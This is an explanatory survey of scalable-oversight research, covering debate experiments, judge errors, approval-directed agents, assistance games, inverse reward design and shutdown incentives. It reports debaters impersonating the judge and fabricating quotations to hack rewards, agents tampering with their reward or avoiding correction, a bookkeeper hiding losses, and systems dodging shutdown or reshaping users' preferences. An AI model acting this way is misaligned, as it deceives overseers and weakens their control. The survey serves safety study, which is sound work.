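Irving and colleagues compare debate with other training methods by replacing the judge with H, a computer program that answers yes or no and whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If H answers alone, it can solve the problems in the class P. If an AI system proposes an answer and H only has to check it, the class grows to NP, which includes problems like sudoku, where a solution may be hard to find but is easy to check. This corresponds to a rater who couldn't have written a good answer but recognizes one.

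In a debate, Alice needs an opening statement that holds up against every reply Bob could make:

there is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂ … such that H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = yes,

where q is the question, Alice chooses x₀, x₂ and so on, and Bob chooses the rest. If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, perfect play solves every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, such as finding the best move in a game of Go with a turn limit.

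Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can settle a hard question. Suppose Alice says there are 78,500 primes below a million, when there are actually 78,498. She must also say how many lie below 500,000. If she gives the true figure, 41,538, her total implies 36,962 in the upper half, which is two too many. Bob points to the upper half, Alice has to divide it again, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and check whether that number is prime.

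The result assumes that the debaters play perfectly and that the judge, H, always checks the last step correctly. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) weakens the first assumption by designing games that the honest debater can expect to win with a realistic amount of computation. But one debater's payoff in these games is the probability that the judge accepts her claim, and the other's is 1 minus that, so the guarantee still requires a judge who checks the last step correctly. Irving and colleagues call the comparison with complexity classes an analogy. A human judge might have to check a moral claim, or an inference in a branch of mathematics whose terms she has never seen.

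### Where the human models are

Debate's explicit human model is the assumption that people judge well enough for honest debaters to win. It leaves out how often judges err and on which questions, so it is much less specific than Boltzmann rationality, which assigns a probability to every choice.

To save the judge's time, Irving and colleagues suggest training a network to predict her verdicts. Like RLHF's reward model, this network is a learned model of human judgment. They expect it can be less capable than the debaters, because judging a debate should be easier than taking part in one. The designers can check the network by showing the same debates to it and to a person. However, the debaters can then win by exploiting the network's errors as well as the person's.

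Debaters may also form an emergent model of their judge, since knowing what persuades the judge helps them win. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) used an evolutionary process to produce written instructions for debaters. Many tell the debater to start by presenting itself as the leading authority on the topic. This is advice about judges that applies to any topic and either side. But the instructions are text outside the network, so they don't show that a debater represents its judge internally.

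In the first experiment, the judge was a neural network that Irving and colleagues had trained to recognize handwritten digits from a few random pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image and each named a digit, one truthfully and one falsely. They then took turns revealing pixels, and the judge decided which of the two digits fitted better. The judge had recognized 59.4% of digits from six random pixels, but when the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. When the liar did not have to commit to one digit and won if the judge made any wrong guess, the honest debater won only 74.4% of debates with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

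Debate also changed which mistakes the judge made. With random pixels, its errors were fairly scattered, while the lies that succeeded in debate were mostly about 8s and 9s. It was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, probably because debaters could reveal only pixels with ink on them, so an honest debater couldn't point to the blank space where an 8 would have had a stroke. The debaters chose their moves by searching thousands of continuations with full access to the judge, which let them find its weaknesses even as the judge's average accuracy rose.

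### Judges who can't read the story

Most experiments with human judges use QuALITY, a collection of hard multiple-choice questions about long stories. In an early study, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 194 online workers had 90 seconds with a story and chose between two answers. They were more accurate when they saw quotations that a writer had selected to support each answer, but the writers' arguments brought no clear further improvement. The researchers suspected that debate needs an exchange, so *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added counterarguments and allowed more time, but these didn't help either.

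Later experiments hid the story from the judges, who saw only the debaters' arguments and short quotations that the software had verified. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), most of the debaters came from a university debate team. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as debaters. Both papers compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single advisor who has to argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half.

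| Experiment | What judges could read | Correct without arguments | Correct with one advisor | Correct with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | The story for up to five minutes, plus quotations | 75% | Not tested | 72% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Arguments and verified quotations | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | Arguments and verified quotations | Not tested | 80% | 78% |
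| Khan and colleagues, AI debaters | Arguments and verified quotations | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Much of the contrast probably comes from whether the judges could read the story. A judge who can read it doesn't need debaters to tell her what it says, but one who can't gets much of the missing evidence from two opponents who have a reason to quote different passages. So these successes show that debate brings out hidden evidence, not that it helps a judge follow reasoning that is too hard for her.

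Consultancy is also a pessimistic baseline. Michael and colleagues made half the advisors lie, so a judge who believed every advisor would be right only half the time. They chose this setup as a worst case of RLHF, in which the rater can't tell true answers from false ones.

GPT-4 helped judges no more in debate than as a lone advisor because it argued less skillfully than people did. It quoted less evidence than the human debaters and often repeated itself. It was also worse at misleading judges, who were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 advised them wrongly but only 60% of the time when a person did. More skilled arguers therefore made debates more informative, but they were also more likely to mislead a judge when advising alone.

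Khan and colleagues tested how persuasiveness affects judges' accuracy by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and using the one that another model, which hadn't read the story, rated most persuasive. AI judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because the side with the right answer gained more, but they became less accurate as lone advisors became more persuasive. The result depends on verified quotations, because a lying debater could otherwise invent another story. The models had also been trained with RLHF, which may have made them better at arguing for true answers than for false ones.

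### Judges who can see the whole problem

Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate in 2024 on tasks that included mathematics, coding and logic. The AI judges could see the whole problem but were weaker than the debaters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes the effects as weak or null. Its own experiments tested when debate helps in this setting. One model proposed and argued for a solution, and in the debates a critic then agreed or disagreed. No model had to defend an answer it judged wrong, so the comparison with a lone advisor was fairer than in the story experiments.

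Debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of debaters and judges, and made no difference in the other two. The score averages how well the judge recognizes right solutions and wrong ones, and the gain came mostly from rejecting more wrong solutions. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the objections without checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the three successful ones also involved the most capable models.

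Elasky and colleagues also removed the rebuttals and found no measurable loss. Almost all the benefit came from a single critique, so these experiments don't support the idea that a long exchange lets a judge settle questions further beyond her ability.

An adversarial format may be wrong for the judges who most need help. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a cooperative format in which two advisors work through their disagreement step by step. For one pair of advisors, the cooperative format beat debate by 6.3% with the weakest AI judge but did about 3% worse with the two stronger ones. A weak judge may find it easier to check an agreement than to decide between two sophisticated arguments, but advisors who cooperate can also agree on something false.

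### Training debaters to win

The experiments described so far used debate to help a judge. The original proposal was to train debaters on the judge's verdicts, which could let them learn the judge's weaknesses. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that training debaters to argue about QuALITY stories made judges more accurate. Each debater had to defend the wrong answer half the time, so the training couldn't show whether a system that chooses its own answers would become more truthful.

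Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, ran that test on competition mathematics. Alice wrote a solution, Bob criticized it, and a weaker AI model judged whether her final answer was right. They sampled the judge's verdict eight times and rewarded each debater with the share in their favor, so if six verdicts favored Alice, she received 0.75 and Bob 0.25. One network learned both roles. Kenton and colleagues knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

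| Training | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| AI judge, with critic | 74.7% |
| Automatic check of the answer | 77.3% |

The difference in peak accuracy is modest and matters less than what happened afterwards. Without a critic, Alice learned to write comments that impersonated the judge. Nearly all of her solutions contained them by 60% of the way through training, and her accuracy fell while her reward rose. With a critic, her accuracy stayed near its peak. That stability matters because designers who lack the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

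Bob also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, his critiques grew longer and he won almost every debate because the judge favored length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but also made subtle errors harder for him to explain. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will exploit the judge unless designers restrict them. One version of Bob's instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but late in training he rarely did, because he received more reward when Alice lost.

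When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by making it answer briefly without reasoning first, Bob, the critic, fabricated quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem. Giving Alice a rebuttal made the judge more reliable, although she used it partly to answer Bob in capital letters. A rebuttal therefore seems more useful when training has taught the critic to mislead, which may be why Elasky and colleagues, who didn't train their debaters, saw no benefit from one.

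In a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and others, solutions also became more accurate, but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model in that experiment could already solve most of its problems, so it had less left to learn about mathematics. Whether a debater learns to be right or to persuade may depend on which earns more reward at that stage of training.

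### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Debate may fail even with a perfect judge if the debaters have limited computing power. Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with a 100-step argument in which exactly one step is flawed, and neither she nor Bob can work out which. Bob may be sure that the conclusion is false, but if he has to challenge one step, he has only a 1% chance of choosing the flawed one. The judge can't solve this by ruling against every argument that Bob distrusts, because sound arguments would then lose too. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020. It doesn't arise in the PSPACE result, where the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the flawed step.

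*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, changes Bob's task. Alice, the prover, still divides her argument into steps, but Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each step is right instead of having to find the wrong one. In the example, he can give each of the hundred steps 99% and still doubt the conclusion, since if errors were independent, all the steps would be right only 37% of the time. Alice can dispute any of his estimates, and the debate then moves to that step. But she doesn't know where the flaw is either, so she can't pick out a step for which 99% is unfair, and she gains nothing by hiding the flaw from both of them.

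The guarantee requires a stability condition, which roughly means that tiny changes in Bob's estimates mustn't reverse the conclusion. Some sound arguments may not meet it. The new rules protect Bob from a problem that is too hard for him, but a person still has to judge the simple claims at the end of the debate, and the rules don't prevent her from judging them wrongly.

### Mistakes that judges share

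A judge makes random errors and also systematic ones, which come from false beliefs that many judges share. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Hilton and Irving, 2025) includes both in a formal model of the judge, a function H: X → ΔY that maps each question in X to a probability distribution over the answers in Y. The debate procedure can only query H. It can remove random error by repeating a question enough times, as voting does in amplification, but systematic error requires another method.

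Even rare errors by the judge can be serious, because the debaters influence which question the judge ends up answering. A judge who errs on 1% of questions will do very well on a test of random questions. But a debater who can steer most debates to a question from that 1% can win most debates with a lie. Hilton and Irving therefore discuss how to change the rules so that debate tolerates a small share of errors in unknown places. Measuring that share requires choosing which questions to test the judge on, and a test on ordinary questions would miss the errors that debaters seek out.

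Debate also has trouble with evidence that overlaps. Five studies that share a dataset provide weaker support for a conclusion than five independent ones. A debater can point this out, but the judge still has to decide how much weaker, and can't determine that from any single step of the argument. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, lists this among the reasons existing methods may fail to supervise AI systems that do alignment research.

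These problems limit what debate can contribute to a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. In 2025, Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case based on debate. According to Elasky and colleagues, it needs debate to supply a trustworthy reward, and it also assumes that training converges, that the debaters explore enough strategies, and that they can avoid obfuscated arguments. Exploration matters because training can't reward or penalize a strategy that the system never tries. *Can we trust the judge* describes one of Buhl and colleagues' proposals, which is to keep Alice fixed while training Bob to find flaws in her answers that a human judge might miss. This could expose mistakes that judges would otherwise share, but only if the judge accepts Bob's objection.

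### Whether persuasive systems help or harm

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) asked whether people could judge debaters who were better than them at persuading and deceiving. Such debaters now exist. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

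This is a strong reason not to trust a lone AI advisor, but weaker evidence against debate. A canvasser usually has no opponent present to object, so raising donations is more like consultancy. In debate both sides can be equally persuasive, so the method depends on whether persuasiveness helps the side with the truth more. Khan and colleagues found that it did, on questions whose answers were in a text that both sides could quote.

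Their judges knew nothing about the stories beforehand, but people already have opinions about most important questions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports that people judged claims about COVID-19 and climate change 4% to 10% more accurately with debate than with a single advisor. Debate helped people with mainstream beliefs most. On COVID-19 claims, it helped them by up to 15.2%, compared with 4.7% for skeptics, who were more often wrong at the start.

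Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, arranged for about half of their judges to start with a false belief about a topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Their experiments involved 507 people. Debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy was about 50% with a single advisor. Debate corrected some people, but 57.6% is not far above guessing, and a training signal that is wrong more than 40% of the time would give a debater many chances to win with a falsehood. A weighted vote among several judges reached 65.3%.

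The AI judges in the same study were more accurate to begin with but benefited less reliably from debate. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. When panels of similar judges discussed their answers, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer did. The opposite happened on diverse panels.

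In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether style alone can change a verdict. Two AI debaters accused different suspects in a detective story, and 369 people each judged one debate. In most of the debates, one side used extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or a tactic that exploits first impressions. These manipulations shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was accusing the culprit. The researchers had selected only manipulations that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the average manipulation may have a smaller effect.

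The opponent's words also stayed the same in the manipulated debates, so it never responded to the new tactics. A trained opponent might tell the judge that the jargon means nothing. It might also learn to use jargon itself, which would cancel the advantage but make both arguments harder to follow. The experiment shows that judges are susceptible to these tactics, but not which response training would produce.

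### Choosing a judge

The choice of judge determines which questions debate can be used for.

| Judge | Questions it can settle | What debaters can exploit |
|---|---|---|
| A person | What she wants, and facts that the debate reduces to something she can check | False beliefs, limited attention and a weakness for confident style |
| An AI model | Similar questions, as far as it has learned how people would judge them | Bias towards length, false claims it doesn't check, and text that imitates its own verdict |
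| A formal checker | Whether a number is prime, a program passes its tests or a player has won at Go | Anything that the rules or tests leave out |

Kenton and colleagues warn that their results with an AI judge may not carry over to subjective questions, where the judge has less basis for telling sound reasoning from a merely plausible argument.

A formal checker avoids this problem, but if it can check the final answer directly, there is little need for a debate. Kenton and colleagues got their best results by checking the answer directly. A checker is more useful when it can settle only the last step, like the single number at the end of the argument about primes. In the vacation debate, a computer could confirm how long an expedited passport takes, but not whether the traveler should prefer a warm beach to a cheaper flight. Only the traveler can settle that, unless the designers give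 the judge a model of her preferences.

Without a judge, no argument counts as winning, so training has nothing to reinforce. Choosing the winner by coin toss wouldn't help, since lies and truth would earn the same reward on average. The designers could instead reward the debaters for agreeing, but Irving and colleagues point out that systems rewarded for seeming honest together could collude by telling lies that are consistent with each other.

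## Approval as the target and approval as evidence of what people want

A debate judge's verdict, a rater's comparison and a customer's thumbs-up all record someone's approval. Designers can make approval the target, so that an answer counts as good if it wins approval, or they can treat approval as evidence from which the system infers what the person wants.

Suppose a rater approves of a chatbot's flattering answer, which had a 50% chance of being better than a plainer one. If she approves of such answers 90% of the time when they are better and 30% of the time when they are worse, her approval raises the probability that this one is better to 75%. If she approves of them 80% of the time either way, the probability stays at 50%. A system that treats approval as evidence would favor the flattering answer only in the first case, while a system whose target is approval receives the same reward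 in both.

RLHF is closer to treating approval as the target. The Bradley–Terry formula treats each verdict as noisy evidence, but only of what raters tend to choose, including any shared liking for flattery, and not of what they want.

Treating approval as evidence requires the right approval rates. Suppose the designers assume that raters approve of better answers 90% of the time and worse ones 30% of the time, but raters actually approve of flattering answers 80% of the time, whether or not they are better. Eight of ten raters then approve of a flattering answer. Each approval triples the odds that the answer is better, and each disapproval divides them by seven, so a system that started at even odds now assigns a 99% probability to the answer being better. More verdicts like these would raise that probability further, even though they contain no information about whether the answer is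 better.

### Approval as the target

Paul Christiano's proposal for approval-directed agents defines a good action as one the agent's human operator would approve of. In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, the agent picks the action a that maximizes V(a), the extent to which the operator would consider that action good "upon reflection", whereas a goal-directed agent maximizes a utility function. The designers of an approval-directed agent don't need a theory of how people err, but the agent needs a learned human model to predict the operator's opinion. If she would still be wrong after reflecting, the agent will act on her mistake.

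An agent that seeks future approval can behave very differently from one that predicts what the operator would approve of now. Suppose an AI bookkeeper can show the owner an honest report, which she would rate 6 out of 10, or hide a loss and show her a report she would rate 9. If it maximizes the rating it will receive, it hides the loss. If it instead predicts how she would rate each plan after hearing all of it, the plan to hide the loss scores close to 0.

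*Act-based approval-directed agents for IDA skeptics* takes this distinction from the researcher Abram Demski and illustrates it with pride. A man who admires a friend for valuing honesty would not trick her into thinking he is honest, even if he were sure to succeed, because he imagines what she would think of the trick. The example suggests that an intelligent agent can be motivated this way, but the essay offers no method for training one.

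It also describes two obstacles. First, a person going about his day considers several plans per second, so no human could review all of an AI system's plans. A learned model of the overseer would have to review them instead, and its judgments may differ from hers. Second, the overseer can't judge a plan for advanced nanotechnology if she doesn't understand the terms. One commenter adds that if imagined approval drifts away from what is good, nothing corrects it.

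*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyzes the incentive to interfere with approval. An agent has this incentive if it can influence the process that produces its reward and doing so would raise the reward it observes. In one of the paper's examples, a hypothetical agent is supposed to learn from feedback whether to gather rocks or diamonds, but gets more reward by changing its own reward function and avoiding correction. The paper also mentions a hypothesis that social media algorithms alter users' emotions to get more "likes".

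One remedy is to have the agent score its plans with its current reward function, which gives it no reason to install one that gives higher scores. Another is to ask people about hypothetical actions. An action that puts the rater in a generous mood then gains no advantage, because she is rating a different action. Neither remedy corrects for a rater who sincerely prefers flattery.

### Approval as evidence in an assistance game

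Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a game in which a person knows the goal and a robot has to infer it. Researchers now usually call it an assistance game. Formally, it is

M = ⟨S, {A_H, A_R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩.

S is the set of possible situations, and A_H and A_R are the sets of actions open to the human and the robot. T gives the probability of each next situation after both have acted. Θ is the set of goals the human might have, and R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) is the reward when the human's goal is θ. P₀ gives the probability of each starting situation and goal, and γ discounts later rewards.

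The game starts with a randomly chosen situation and goal, and only the person sees the goal. The person and the robot then act, see each other's actions, and receive the same reward. A robot that learns that its owner wants coffee will therefore fetch her coffee without wanting any itself. It also gains nothing by tricking her into approving, because approval isn't part of the reward. In practice, though, the robot can't observe the goal, so it must act on an estimate that depends on its model of the person.

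Games with hidden information can be extremely hard to solve, but this one is simpler because only the person's goal is hidden. The robot can play optimally by tracking the current situation and a probability for each goal, without keeping the full history.

The game also changes how a sensible person behaves. In one example, a person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. The robot starts out treating every θ as equally likely, and hers is 0.52. If she acted as though the robot weren't there, she would make two paperclips. The robot would infer a θ of about 0.75 and make 90 more, and the 92 paperclips would be worth 47.84 to her. If she makes one of each instead, the robot infers that she is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, for a total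 value of 51. Her own two items are worth 0.04 less this way, but the robot's are worth 3.2 more.

Inverse reinforcement learning normally assumes that a demonstrator acts as she would if no robot were learning from her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this is generally not her best strategy, even when the robot assumes she will follow it. Designers should therefore expect people to teach the robot what they want. The robot then needs a model of how they teach, because, as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out, its inference depends on the person's entire policy and not only on the action it sees. For example, a person who makes one paperclip and one staple shows that she is nearly indifferent between them only if she would have made two paperclips had she cared more about paperclips.

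The optimal solution assumes that the human and the robot can coordinate perfectly beforehand, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a real robot could not rely on this. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) instead offers efficient algorithms for learning near-optimal behavior, but these specify how both the human and the assistant should learn.

### A written reward as evidence

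Designers who write a reward function by hand might seem to have avoided interpreting anyone. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, argue that even a written reward is only evidence of what its author wants. They assume that she chose it because it led to good behavior in the environment she had in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V),

where V is the average true reward that a robot following the written one would earn in that environment. This is the Boltzmann formula again, with reward functions as the options and β as the designer's skill at choosing them.

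In their example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks of lava, so her reward function doesn't penalize it. Her test environment contained no lava, so she would have been equally likely to write this function whether or not she minded lava. The formula therefore leaves the robot's initial probabilities about lava unchanged, whereas a robot that took the reward function literally would treat lava as harmless.

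Suppose a shortcut across lava saves 5 points of travel time, and there is a 10% chance that lava takes away 100 points. The average loss is 10, so the robot should go around. If the chance is 2%, the average loss is 2, and a robot that maximizes its average reward will cross. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combine the inference with risk-averse planning, which gives extra weight to bad possibilities. In their simulated grid worlds, this did substantially better than following the written reward literally.

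The method relies on a model of the designer rather than on the reward function being correct. According to *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), it assumes we know which reward functions she was choosing among and how a robot would behave under each. It also needs to know where she expected the robot to work. If the robot wrongly assumed that Alice had tested it near lava, it would take her failure to mention lava as a sign that lava is harmless.

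### When the account of human error is wrong

Uncertainty about the goal can give a robot a reason to accept being switched off. Suppose a robot's plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Going ahead is worth 2 on average. If the owner knows whether the plan is good and can stop the robot, letting her decide is worth 6. But if the robot assumes she makes the wrong decision more than 40% of the time, letting her decide is worth less than 2, and it will go ahead without her.

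*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that infers its owner's goal from her orders. If the inferring robot's model of its owner is right, it does at least as well on average as the obedient robot, and the two do equally well only when the owner never errs. The inferring robot does better by disobeying orders that are probably mistakes.

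The comparison can reverse when the robot's model omits something its owner might care about. Suppose an owner tells her robot not to vacuum in the afternoon because the baby is asleep, but the robot's model includes only dirt and electricity. No combination of these explains the order, so the robot treats it as a mistake and vacuums. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots with missing features obeyed too little and could do worse than blindly obedient ones. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary but still learned the goal.

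This suggests giving a robot too many possible goals rather than too few. Milli and colleagues also propose a test in which the robot obeys its first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether its model, given only that order, would have led it to choose the ordered action. If the model would often have led to a different action, it is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. The test improved results when features were missing and did no harm otherwise, though the simulated owners all followed the Boltzmann formula.

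*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a single wrong sign can remove the incentive to obey. A system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the person knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programming error changes the formula to 2 + 52θ, which makes the risky action look better than the safe one whatever θ is.

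A shutdown order normally works because the system infers from it that θ is probably 1. The faulty system makes the same inference but concludes that the risky action is worth 54, so it carries on. This happens in 5% of games and loses 50 each time. Averaged over all games, that is a loss of 2.5, which is more than the person can gain in the other games. Hard-coding the system to obey the shutdown order allows an average gain of 0.9. But the faulty system will avoid situations in which the shutdown button works if it can.

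The theorems about deferring to people assume that the system's probabilities are right. Carey objects that a shutdown button is for cases where other safeguards have failed, including the system's own reasoning about what people want. A system whose target is approval has no model of human error that could be wrong, but a mistake in predicting approval could be just as serious.

### When the system changes the person

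An assistance game assumes that the person's goal stays the same. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when a system can change that goal. In its example, a recommendation system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he would rate this −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates being shown more at +100. If the system stops, he returns to his original views. The best policy depends on whether it is judged by Bob's original ratings or by those he gives as a conspiracy theorist.

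| Whose judgment counts | What the best policy does |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Converts him if there are at least three steps, since −100 + 100 + 100 is positive |
| Bob's at the end | Converts him, even if there is only one step |
| Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone, but keeps him a conspiracy theorist if he already was one |
| Every possible Bob must prefer the policy to doing nothing | Does nothing |

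Carroll and colleagues see RLHF for chatbots as similar to the second row, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

A person's original judgment can also be wrong about what they would enjoy. Suppose Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. An assistant that follows his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he becomes. Making the system ignore the future doesn't reliably help either, because clickbait gets the click immediately and disappoints the user later.

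Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find that each either permits influence that seems objectionable or is so cautious that the system often does nothing. They also note that the influence can seem welcome in a different story with the same numbers. For example, Bob might dread exercise but come to love it after a push, and the numbers alone don't determine whether his earlier or later preferences should count.

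Treating approval as evidence doesn't avoid this problem. A robot that assumes Bob's goal is fixed will, like the navigation app that advertised the bakery, count his new taste as what he wanted all along.

### The case against preferences as the target

Both approaches can also be criticized for targeting preferences at all. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, rather than having them as basic facts about themselves, and that preferences vary with context. Even perfect inference might therefore find no single reward function that explains a person's behavior.

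Some values may also not be comparable. Suppose a woman can't decide between a job abroad and staying near a sick parent. If she were indifferent, an extra $100 in salary would settle it. It probably wouldn't, so the options aren't equal, but neither is better. A single number for each option can't represent this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving each option a range or several separate scores. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for allowing incomplete preferences, starting from a version of the assistance game.

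Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning AI systems with standards suited to their roles, such as those of a good assistant, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. The designers of the flattering chatbot would then ask whether a good assistant would give that answer, even if the user likes flattery. This makes it easier to explain why a system should sometimes disappoint its user. But someone has to judge what the standard requires in each case, as with the written principles of Constitutional AI, so this approach still needs a model of human judgment. The paper presents its proposals as a research agenda rather than a decisive argument.

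### AssistanceZero and the hidden house

Researchers had mostly studied assistance games in tiny worlds with around ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game in Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house from a blueprint, helped by an assistant that can't see the blueprint. Correctly placing or removing a block earns 1 point, and doing so incorrectly loses 1.

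PPO, the usual algorithm in RLHF, failed at this. An assistant that doesn't know the goal often places the wrong block, so early in training the PPO assistant mostly learned to build nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant might learn to stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

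AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from acting on it. One network predicts which block belongs in each location, what the person will do next, which actions are promising and how well the game will go. A search procedure uses these predictions to try out sequences of moves, as AlphaZero does in chess and Go. Working with the same simulated person, the best PPO assistant built 7% of the house and AssistanceZero built 27%.

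Training needs a simulated person, so the researchers compared eight models of human behavior. They recorded five people in 18 building sessions, nine of them with a human assistant. The table shows four of the models, playing alone. The loss is the logarithmic penalty used in behavioral cloning, and lower is better.

| Human model | Loss per recorded human action | Share of house built after 10 minutes |
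|---|---|---|
| PPO, approximating Boltzmann rationality | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Behavioral cloning | 1.89 | 41% |
| Behavioral cloning plus planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | Not applicable | 80% |

The models that assumed near-rational behavior built much faster than people and were bad at predicting people's actions. Assistants trained with them also did worst when paired with other human models. The cloned model predicted individual actions best, but its errors compounded and it built too slowly. Adding planning corrected its speed with little loss of accuracy and generally produced the best assistants. Combining a learned human model with an explicit one therefore worked better than using either alone, at least in a task where everyone's goal is easy to state.

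The simulated person, played by that combined model, took 245 actions to build 90% of a house alone. This fell only to 241 with an assistant trained to imitate a human assistant, but to 179 with AssistanceZero, and that pair completed 93% of the house. This comparison favors AssistanceZero, which had trained with the same simulated person, so the test with 16 real people is more informative. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. Participants were impressed that when they removed one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant would remove others like them.

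Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare AssistanceZero with full RLHF, partly because raters would struggle to judge single moves, such as a step to the left. The experiment therefore doesn't show that treating behavior as evidence of what people want beats training on approval. It also avoided the difficulties that Carroll and Zhi-Xuan and their colleagues raise, because the blueprint gave each participant a fixed, precise goal.

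Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how the method might train chatbots. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge from the task description whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would have a reason to ask clarifying questions and would get no reward for fooling the simulated user. But it could still gain by fooling the judge, and what it learned about users would depend on how realistically a language model plays a user.

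*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes an assistant that relies less on guessing the user's goal. It is rewarded for increasing the user's empowerment, meaning her ability to bring about the changes she wants, and its training needs only existing text and no new ratings. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred it to a strong baseline 78% of the time, and it made 38% fewer suggestions. This training gives less incentive for flattery, but increasing what a user can do is not always what she needs, for example when she has asked for help resisting a temptation.
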